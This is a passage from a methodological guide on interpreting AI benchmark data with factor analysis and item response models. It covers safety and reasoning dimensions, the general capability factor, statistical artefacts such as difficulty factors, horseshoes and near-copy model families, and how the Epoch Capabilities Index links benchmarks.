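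The model does this well at a strictness of 0 only because it can tell the two requests apart. If it couldn't, and refused each half the time at a strictness of 0, it would get both right at most 25% of the time at any strictness. The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is therefore a second trait, and for this one, higher is better. The correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 suggest that the 134 models differ largely in strictness. But each refusal benchmark alone leaves 41–55% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard ability unexplained, and some of that may come from differences in this second trait.

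### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) provides evidence that this second trait is partly general reasoning. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted a multidimensional item response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the fit didn't use those labels. The fit produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

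| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly resisting jailbreaks | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

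The numbers for HarmBench and WildJailbreak are probably negative because higher values of the fitted trait mean a less safe model, while safer models score higher on both benchmarks. The direction of a fitted trait is arbitrary, and Ai2 doesn't explain the negative numbers.

WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts also include 250 harmless ones. Ai2 found that scores on these were more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety, which fits the idea that answering harmless requests depends on understanding them. The harmless prompts have little effect on the overall score because they make up only a ninth of the total.

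BBQ scores are a weak measure of the safety dimension. One BBQ question involves a grandfather and a grandson trying to book an Uber. A model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid the stereotype about age, so a low score may reflect poor comprehension more than bias.

On WMDP, missing knowledge counts as safe, so a model that gets better at reasoning in general will tend to look less safe. The knowledge may well be dangerous, but the score doesn't show whether the model would share it with someone who meant harm. Averaging BBQ with WMDP would largely cancel out the effect of reasoning, much as the refusal average cancels out the effect of strictness.

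The correlations are partly circular, because Ai2 estimated the two dimensions from the same responses that make up the benchmark scores. Predicting held-out responses is a fairer test, and the fit got 79% of them right, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the ordinary average ranked models on held-out questions slightly better than the fit did.

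Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and found the same two dimensions. This shows that the procedure is stable, but other benchmarks might give a different result. An analysis can find only the traits that its benchmarks cover. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not have found a clear reasoning factor. All of Ai2's models also date from March 2025 or earlier.

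### The case for one general capability factor

Scores on capability benchmarks are more strongly correlated. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in human test scores. Krakauer also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance among 591 language models. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence.

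In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

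This is good evidence that a single number can summarise much of the difference between these models, but it doesn't show that there is only one trait. In the second row of the first table, one dimension also explained 75% of the variance, even though the benchmarks formed two distinct pairs.

Benchmarks outside the ten may also behave differently. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. For the six models with results on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, the correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.87. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume the general factor extends to every kind of task, including paid work.

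*AI Cartography* tested for narrower traits directly. Its preferred structure, called a bifactor structure, gives each model one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. Both affect the chance of passing an item:

P(pass) = σ(a₀g + a_k s_k − b)

Here g is the general ability and s_k is whatever else the items in benchmark k have in common. This structure predicted held-out responses better than a single general factor did (0.95 against 0.90 on the measure described earlier), but six unrelated benchmark abilities with no general factor also reached 0.95. The reason to include g is that scores on different benchmarks are correlated, which six unrelated abilities can't explain.

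The choice between g and the average score matters most at the top. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth by average score stayed there when the paper ranked them by g. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The paper attributes the change to noise in the leaderboard scores. Errors in the estimates of g probably contributed too, since small errors can reorder closely matched models.

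### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, and that alone can create a general factor. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be zero.

In *AI Cartography*, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in general ability. Ability specific to MMLU-Pro rose by 0.52, while the abilities specific to the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Scores on those five benchmarks therefore improve with size almost entirely through general ability.

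Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much model size explains the correlation between scores on different tasks. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters.

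Parameter count therefore explains some, but not most, of the general factor. It is also a rough measure of scale, because models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. Those differences could raise or lower many scores together, so the remaining 0.48 isn't necessarily evidence of a general ability either.

Kearns also added size as a variable in the factor analysis and argued that this removed a dominant factor that mostly reflected size. In the ordinary analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the new one, the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%. But the new analysis also converted the scores to a logistic scale that allows for guessing. With that conversion and no size variable, the two largest factors still accounted for 41% and 37%, so the conversion, not the size variable, seems to have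 split the dominant factor.

Kearns also left out each task in turn and predicted how the top fifth of models would score on it. The new method had a lower average error than one based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks. Among those 19, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Part of this came from newer models being better at everything, and removing the trend with release date reduced the share to 77%.

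Krakauer then used four benchmarks to compare models from different periods.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The fall coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which may be especially strong in mathematics. But the last row is based on only four models. With so few, the first component would explain roughly 60–65% of the variance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release instead of separating the periods, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

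A fall could also occur without any specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and a part specific to the benchmark. If the standard deviation of the general levels is three times that of the specific parts, the benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first component explains 92.5% of the variance in four of them. If the models are closer together, so that the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation is 0.5 and the share is 62.5%. Only the spread of general levels differs between the two groups. Recent frontier models may well be closer to one another than the mixed group from 2023, especially on benchmarks where they all score near the ceiling.

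### Why a general factor need not be a mechanism

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, but it can't show what happens inside any of them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a pattern in the correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern, and the pattern can exist without such a capacity.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that human intelligence tests could produce a general factor even if no general skill exists. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Every pair of tests correlates positively, and a factor analysis finds a strong general factor. Language models could show the same pattern if larger models simply learn more separate skills from more text.

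The general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample included only models of one size with the same training, the factor might almost disappear, even though the models themselves would be unchanged.

To find evidence of a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change a model, for example by training it on mathematics and testing whether unrelated skills improve. The comparisons in *AI Cartography* suggest that training can instead move traits in opposite directions. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 1.03 lower on the one specific to MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories. Their general ability was 0.22 lower. Because these figures compare different models, they don't show what the tuning did to any one of them.

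## Rule out artefacts that look like structure

Factor analysis can find two factors in responses that a single trait produced. The extra factor is an artefact, a pattern that comes from the items, the scoring, the sample of models or the analysis. Maps and clusters of models can also contain artefacts.

### Easy and hard items can split into two factors

Suppose one trait orders the items perfectly, so that any model that passes an item also passes every easier one. Even then, two items correlate perfectly only if they have the same pass rate. If the easier item has a pass rate of p and the harder one a pass rate of q, their correlation is

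√( q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)] )

Two perfectly ordered items with pass rates of 90% and 10% have a correlation of only 0.11, because 80% of the models pass the easier item and fail the harder one. The table gives the correlations among four perfectly ordered items.

| Pass rate | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
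| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2.0, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3. With 100 models, parallel analysis would keep two factors, which an analyst might call basic and advanced reasoning.

Real responses are noisier, which lowers all the correlations, but the split remains. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve and every item has a discrimination of 1.7. Two items with 90% pass rates then correlate at about 0.25, while an item with a 90% pass rate and one with a 10% pass rate correlate at about 0.10. In a benchmark with 50 items at 90% and 50 at 10%, the two largest eigenvalues are about 18 and 8. With 200 models and 100 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue would be only about 3.

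This artefact has misled experts. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, describes a hearing test in which people had to tell apart tones that differed by 0.5 to 30 cycles per second. In 1941, the psychologist J. P. Guilford found three factors in the results, each strongest at a different level of difficulty. He couldn't explain them but accepted that they were distinct abilities. Later that year, Ferguson, in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, pointed out that the maximum correlation between two items falls as the gap in their difficulty grows, so more levels of difficulty generally produce more factors. Bond finds this more convincing than the idea of three separate abilities to hear small differences in pitch.

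The underlying cause is that ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight-line relationship between the trait and the response, while the item characteristic curve is S-shaped. The analysis needs extra factors to fit the curvature. Hattie, in *Methodology Review*, describes simulations by McDonald and Ahlawat (1974), who found no spurious factors when the relationship was a straight line. Items with S-shaped curves can produce a series of them. McDonald and Ahlawat therefore wanted to replace the term "difficulty factors" with "factors due to nonlinearity". They also showed that a factor whose loadings follow item difficulty can still be real, so a plot of loadings against pass rates can suggest that a factor is spurious but can't prove it.

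Schweizer and Reiß (2019), in *On the Contextual Conditions Driving a Difficulty Factor*, simulated responses with a single source and found that a wide range of difficulties was not enough on its own to produce the artefact, though very easy and very hard items could produce an extra factor.

One remedy is to use the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that passing or failing each item depends on a continuous quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the correlation between two items' quantities. It would be 1 for every pair in the table. But guessing distorts it, and Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986), in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, warn that its sampling error varies widely with item difficulty. Another remedy is Loevinger's H, one of the measures that Hardy and colleagues list. It divides the covariance of two items by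 the largest value their pass rates allow, and is also 1 for every pair here.

Choosing a type of correlation means making an assumption about the data. In *Refactor Analysis*, Hardy (2026) used one-factor solutions to reconstruct the original responses in 200 public datasets. The usual measures of fit to the correlations were only weakly related to how well the reconstructions matched the responses, especially for held-out data. It is safer to fit item response models, whose curves are already S-shaped, with one and two traits and compare how well they predict held-out responses.

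The opposite mistake is to treat a perfect ordering as proof of a single trait. Hattie gives the example of ten items that test ten different abilities, one suited to each school grade from 1 to 10. If an average pupil from each grade takes the test, the results will probably form a perfect scale, because older pupils are better at all ten. Scores from AI models of different sizes and generations could form the same pattern. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that 20 models on each of four benchmarks mostly passed items up to some level of difficulty and failed the harder ones. The paper says a single trait would produce this pattern, but separate skills that improve together could produce it too.

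### A single line can look like a curve

The same artefact can appear in a map of the models. The next table shows five models' answers to four perfectly ordered items, along with each model's two coordinates from a principal component analysis.

| Model | Items passed | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| B | Easiest one | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| C | Easiest two | 0.00 | −0.54 |
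| D | Easiest three | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| E | All four | 0.97 | 0.44 |

On a plot, the models form a U, with the weakest and strongest at the tips. The second component is roughly the number of hard items passed minus the number of easy items passed, which is 0 for A, −2 for C and 0 for E. The models differ only in how far along the line they are, but an analyst might conclude that the weakest and strongest share a trait that C lacks.

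The second component explains 18% of the variance here, and adding data doesn't remove it. With a very large number of evenly spaced models and items, the first component explains 61% and the second still explains 15%.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes worked out the mathematics of this pattern in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008). Statisticians call it a horseshoe, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. It arises when a method compresses long distances. In the table, A and C disagree on two items and A and E on four, so counting disagreements puts E twice as far from A as C is. Principal components use straight-line distance, which here is the square root of that count, so E is only 1.4 times as far away and the line has to bend to fit.

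Diaconis and colleagues applied a related method to 669 votes by 401 members of the United States House of Representatives in 2005. The resulting map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. The gap between the parties was real, but each curve mostly reflected an ordering of that party's members.

An analyst can check for a horseshoe by plotting the second component against the first. If the models lie close to a smooth curve, the second component adds almost no information to the first. Models far from the curve may differ in a way the first component does not capture.

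Even position along the curve can mix two things. Two Republicans in the voting data each took the liberal side on three of the 20 votes a campaign group had selected, but never on the same bill. They had the same liberal rating but were 125 places apart in the map's ordering. Two AI models with equal scores can likewise succeed on different questions and be far apart in such an ordering.

### Near-copies make the sample smaller than it looks

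Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. If one base model is poor at a certain kind of question and 40 entries derive from it, those entries may form a cluster, and factor analysis may find a factor that separates them from the other models. *AI Cartography* calls this pseudo-replication and warns that it makes estimates look too precise and biases the structure toward the largest model families.

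Suppose 100 models belong to ten families of ten, and on each of two unrelated benchmarks, scores within a family correlate at 0.8. If the models were independent, the correlation between the benchmarks would have a standard error of 0.10. With these families, the standard error is 0.26, about the same as with 15 independent models. Chance correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 would be common, and an analyst would often mistake them for evidence of a shared trait.

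To filter out related models, Land and Bikel (2026) set a cut-off of 0.8 for the correlation between two models' responses. This method doesn't depend on the models' names, but the correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty between items. If two unrelated models each have a 98% chance of passing each item in the same half of a benchmark and a 2% chance of passing each of the rest, their responses correlate at 0.92, so the cut-off would remove one of them. Correlating the residuals from a fitted item response model would avoid most of this problem.

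*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) sorted 148 models into 96 families by the first part of their names and kept the highest-scoring model in each. An index of how many dimensions the scores cover fell from 4.80 to 4.33. Some of that fall may come from dropping a third of the models and keeping only the best in each family, so the result needs a comparison with random sets of 96 models.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares five named families, requires at least 20 models in each for its main analysis, and tests its results on splits in which no owner's models appear on both sides. One reason to split by owner as well as by architecture is that, in *AI Cartography*, who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance in leaderboard scores, more than the model's architecture did.

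A shared origin doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) built families of variants with known origins. In a family of ten based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 63% to between 14% and 41%. The estimated similarity between variants also depended heavily on the measure used. For the five fully fine-tuned variants, the median correlation was 0.89 when pooled and 0.46 on a score-matched measure.

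Resampling the items doesn't show whether a pattern depends on particular families. The paper gives narrow margins of error for its family of 20 variants, but says these show only how precisely the items measure those 20. To check this dependence, the analyst can resample whole families or leave them out one at a time.

### Items can group by their correct answer

Answer format and scoring can create groups of items too. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* analysed the responses of 1,348 leaderboard models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. It used a latent space item response model, which places models and items on the same two-dimensional map:

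P(pass) = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here β is the item's easiness, and the distance is between the model and the item on the map. A model is close to the items it passes more often than we would expect from its ability, so items that favour the same models end up close together.

Within several tasks, items with the same correct answer grouped together. In a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" were in one part of the map and the 105 with the answer "Yes" were in another. Responses to another task, Web of Lies, suggest that this may happen because some models give the same answer to every item. One model passed all 122 "Yes" items and none of the 128 "No" items, as it would by always answering "Yes". Another model passed all the "No" items and none of the "Yes" items.

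To measure the grouping, the researchers took each item's ten nearest neighbours within the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They compared this with the average count over 200 shuffles of the correct answers within each task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every neighbour matches, the result was 0.96 for yes/no items, 0.89 for true/false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

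They then tested whether scoring affects the grouping, using 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. An evaluator can take a model's answer to be the label with the highest probability, such as "(B)", or the option text with the highest probability, such as "bottlenose dolphin". With the same prompt, scoring the labels instead of the text raised the grouping measure by 0.06 with 17 of the models (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09) and by 0.09 with all 18. Printing the labels while still scoring the text did not increase the measure. The scoring rule therefore contributes to the pattern, but the effect is small, and labels also differ from option texts in length.

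A fixed preference for certain letters doesn't fully explain the results either. When the researchers relabelled the options without changing their text or order, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%.

The researchers next added a term for each model's tendency to do better or worse on items with a particular correct answer. The grouping of yes/no items fell from 0.96 to 0.11 when each task had its own terms, and to 0.37 when the tasks shared them. Removing the shared terms from the scores changed the ranking. The table shows two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers.

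| Model | Correct answers | Rank with the answer effect | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Phi-3-mini | 3,253 | 396 | 814 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3,239 | 344 | 97 |

On 2,158 items, one of these models was right and the other wrong, so their similar totals hide a large difference. But the size of the changes in rank depends on how the answer categories are weighted. The researchers couldn't separate a model's general level from the average of its answer effects using responses alone, so they set that average to zero across 41 answer categories, weighted equally. Seventeen of these categories are numbers from one counting task, which makes up only 4% of the items. DeepSeek did relatively well on that task. If the researchers had weighted each category by its number of items, the average effect on a model's score would have been zero for every model, and removing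 it would have changed no ranks.

Models also moved less when each task had its own answer terms. Half moved by 22 places or fewer, compared with 61 or fewer when tasks shared terms, and Phi and DeepSeek ended up 386 places apart instead of 717. The study therefore doesn't show that either model's original rank was wrong by hundreds of places.

Adjusting for the answers also did not reproduce the effect of changing the scoring rule. Among the 17 models, the ranking from label scoring had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring without labels. After the researchers excluded answer effects from the scores, the correlation fell to 0.88. An evaluator who wants to know how models rank under text scoring should therefore score the text directly rather than rely on this adjustment.

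The map also contained more than this artefact. For 100 of the models, it improved the prediction of held-out responses even after the fit accounted for the task and the correct answer, raising the average probability assigned to each response from 70.2% to 71.7%. But the held-out responses came from the same models and items, so similarities within model families could account for some of the gain.

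### Naming a factor after seeing its loadings

A plausible name for a factor is weak evidence that the name is right. Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, and most pairs share something an analyst could name a factor after, such as a topic, a language or a grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' names for their three safety factors, and Kearns's interpretation of the dominant factor as model size, are therefore hypotheses about what the benchmarks share.

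A fairer test is to write down predictions based on the factor's name before collecting more data. If the factor reflects truthfulness, new factual questions in a different format should load on it, but refusal prompts scored by the same grader as TruthfulQA should not.

The analyst can also ask reviewers to sort items into those with high and low loadings, using only the proposed definition of the factor. The items should have similar pass rates, so that reviewers can't succeed by recognising the hard ones. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* includes a similar blinded review, with 50 matched pairs of items per benchmark.

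### Simulate one trait and repeat the analysis

A simulation can show how often a single trait would produce the observed pattern:

1. Fit a one-trait item response model to the real response matrix, with a lower limit for guessing if the items need one.
2. Simulate new responses from the fitted parameters, as in the earlier stability check, and leave the same cells empty.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the new matrix, including the filters, the choice of correlation and the rule for counting factors.
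4. Do this many times, and count how often the pattern is at least as strong as in the real data.

In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard items, suppose the second eigenvalue is 8 and 412 of 999 simulated matrices have one at least as large. Counting the real matrix, the probability is 413 in 1,000, or 41%, so the second factor is not evidence of a second trait. If only three simulated matrices reached 8, the probability would be 0.4%, and one trait would be an unlikely explanation. A note to Bond's article recommends this use of simulated data as a baseline.

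A small probability doesn't prove that a second trait exists. The simulated models respond independently once their abilities are fixed, so a family of near-copies in the real data will look like structure that one trait can't explain. The analyst should remove near-copies first, or simulate related models with correlated responses. Guessing or a biased scoring rule will also look like extra structure if the fitted formula leaves it out.

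Shuffling each item's results across the models is simpler, but it tests whether the items are correlated at all rather than whether there is more than one trait. It keeps the pass rates but removes every real correlation between items, including those due to ability. In the example, the largest eigenvalue after shuffling would be about 3, so a second eigenvalue of 8 would look significant even though there is only one trait. For a similar reason, Brian O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, advises against using this form of parallel analysis on single items.

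Shuffling labels, as the latent-space study did with correct answers, tests whether a pattern matches the labels better than chance. It can't show that the labels cause the pattern. For example, the "No" items in a task might also be longer or involve more steps, and either difference could produce the same match.

Testing new models can show whether a pattern depends on one family or period. *BenchScope* (2026) found that scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro were closely correlated in seven groups of models, with coefficients from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 within the Qwen family. The paper's conclusion that the correlation is a fundamental property of the two benchmarks is too strong, because all seven groups came from the same leaderboard. Models from other developers or a later year would be a harder test. Testing new models can't reveal a fault in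 the items or the grader, because it will affect their scores too.

Changing the scoring rule can expose artefacts of scoring. If a factor disappears when people grade the full answers, or when the evaluator scores the text of each option instead of its letter, the original rule probably produced it. But the new rule may have its own biases or test a slightly different skill. A factor can also persist because both rules share a flaw, such as the same errors in the answer key.

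There may be two traits even if the simulation shows that one is enough. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2020) proves that if one trait affects another over time, the responses can come to look as if they had a single source, and data from one point in time can't distinguish this from a true single source. The paper's examples are surveys of anxiety and depression, but a single response matrix has the same limit because it records each model only once. Measuring both skills repeatedly during training could help to separate them.

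## Read gaps, clusters and trends in estimated ability

In a plot of estimated abilities, the distances between models depend largely on the formula the analyst chose. So do any groups the models appear to form and the apparent speed at which new ones are improving. The responses determine the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

### Order and distance

Suppose three models, released a year apart, have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 under the Rasch formula. An analyst could replace every ability and every difficulty with its exponential, so that the abilities become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. If t is the new ability and s the new difficulty, the formula becomes

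P(pass) = t / (t + s)

This is Rasch's original 1960 version, and it gives the same probability as the modern one for every model and item.

| Model | Ability | Exponential of ability | Chance of passing an item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Second | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| Third | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

The ability column shows steady progress, but in the next column the second year's gain is 2.7 times the first year's. Both columns predict the same passes and failures, so no amount of response data can provide evidence for one over the other.

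The analyst can change the ability scale in any way that keeps the models in order, and the fit will be exactly as good as before. Each model moves to its new position, and the analyst redraws each item's curve so that every model keeps its chance of passing every item. Distances between models become definite only when the analyst requires the curves to have a particular shape, such as the logistic S. Mokken scaling only requires the curves to rise, so it gives an order but no distances.

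In the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that AI benchmark data are rarely enough to determine whether scores rise with ability along a logistic curve or a straight line. If the curve is logistic, going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. If the relationship is a straight line, the first step takes about one and a half times as much gain as the second. Lewis cites a comparison in which the two shapes fitted a large collection of benchmark scores about equally well, each explaining 86–87% of the variance.

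More data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings once used a formula derived from the bell curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted, so the logistic curve replaced it. For AI models, similar evidence would have to come from scores near 0 and 100%, where benchmarks are noisiest.

### What a unit of ability means

A defender of the Rasch formula can reply that equal distances on its ability scale represent equal changes in the odds of passing. One extra logit, the scale's unit, multiplies those odds by about 2.7 for any model on any item. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, says that the formula's special properties justify treating total scores as measurements, and that the two- and three-parameter formulas describe the data better but lack these properties.

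In a two-parameter model, a unit of ability no longer has the same effect on every item. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and by 7.4 on one with a discrimination of 2. But on any one item, equal steps in ability still multiply the odds equally, so an analyst can still compare two gaps if the curves really are logistic. Lewis's conclusion that the second parameter breaks the scale therefore goes a little too far.

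The more serious problem is that a logit measures the log-odds of answering these questions correctly, while people usually want to know something broader, such as how good a model is at mathematics. The responses don't show that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in mathematical ability. Even for measuring performance on these questions alone, odds are as meaningful as log-odds, so it is equally correct to say that the table above shows a steady rise in log-odds or an accelerating rise in odds.

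Lewis also describes a puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell. If every model above an item's ability threshold passed it and every model below failed, the responses would order the models perfectly but give no distances between them. It seems odd that sharper items would remove the unit of measurement. One possible answer is that items give more information when the chance of passing rises gradually with ability, but this works only if the randomness in the responses reflects ability and not just noise.

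### Clusters and the assumed bell curve

Whether models appear to form clusters also depends on the scale. Suppose six models have abilities of −1.2, −1, −0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1.2, which looks like two groups. An analyst could relabel them 1 to 6, evenly spaced, but the item curves would then have a steep stretch between 3 and 4. For an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 on the original scale, the chance of passing would rise from 17% for the third model to 83% for the fourth. That large difference in pass rates is real on either scale, but the data don't determine whether to describe it as a gap between models or a steep stretch of the curve.

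Many fits also assume that abilities follow a bell curve. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, tested this assumption on 504 sets of human responses to tests and surveys. Lee fitted each set twice, once with a bell curve and once with a flexible distribution that used the responses to set the share of people at each of 121 ability levels. Lee then found the ability level where the two fits differed most in the share of people below it.

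The disagreement had a median of 11 percentage points, and it exceeded 10 points in 56% of the data sets and 20 points in 18%. Many distributions were lopsided or had heavy tails, but few had more than one pronounced hump. The median disagreement was 7 points for cognitive and educational tests and 14 for opinion surveys. In simulations with 5,000 people whose abilities did follow a bell curve, the flexible method produced a disagreement of only about 1 point, so the method itself is unlikely to explain most of the result.

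The choice mattered less for individual scores. The typical person's score moved by 0.09 standard deviations, and in the median data set about 5% of people crossed a line one standard deviation from the average. In one data set, however, the flexible fit had two humps instead of the bell curve's single peak. Lee warns that such humps may reflect two populations, but may also result from selection, local dependence or the wrong item formula.

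A short test can hide the gap between two groups of models. Suppose half the models have an ability of −1 and the other half an ability of 1, and every item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. With five items, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are about equally common, each at 19–20% of models, because luck blurs the two groups together. With 20 items, the scores form clear humps at 5 and 15, and fewer than 2% of models score exactly 10.

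A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lowers the estimated ability from 1.39 to 0.68 for four passes out of five, and from 1.10 to 0.88 for 15 out of 20. But a higher score on the same test still gets a higher estimate, so the prior moves the humps closer together without merging them. The second hump disappears only if the analyst plots the assumed distribution of abilities, which has one peak regardless of the responses. It is safer to plot the individual estimates with their standard errors and repeat the fit with a flexible distribution. However, Lee required at least 500 people per data set, and few benchmarks have results from that many distinct models.

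Two humps that remain in estimated ability may still reflect the choice of models more than a real gap in AI capability. If a leaderboard lists many small open models and many frontier systems but few in between, the abilities will form two clusters. Testing some mid-sized models would fill the gap.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Plotting ability over several years is harder because benchmarks saturate and no single one covers the whole period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method. It uses the two-parameter formula but treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

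score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, equivalent to discrimination.

In this invented example, models A and C share no benchmark, but B links them.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | – |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, A is one unit below the difficulty of the old benchmark and B is two units above it, so B is three units ahead of A. B is also two units below the difficulty of the new benchmark and C is level with it, so C is two units ahead of B and five ahead of A. But if the new benchmark has a slope of 2, C is one unit ahead of B and four ahead of A. The distance between old and new models therefore depends on the slopes, which the analyst has to estimate from models tested on the same benchmark.

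Ho and colleagues estimated ability from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit did not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. It assumes that one number describes each model and that the benchmarks all have S-shaped curves that differ only in position and slope.

The first assumption is only roughly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimates. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

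The index now uses a Bayesian fit, which Barry (2026) announced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the priors on capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so the fit doesn't assume that abilities follow a bell curve. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model gets a 90% interval relative to those two. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

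### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the estimated capability of models that were the best available at release. Capability rose by 0.35 units per year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

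The statistical evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. The acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues set for a detection. When they simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 2.6.

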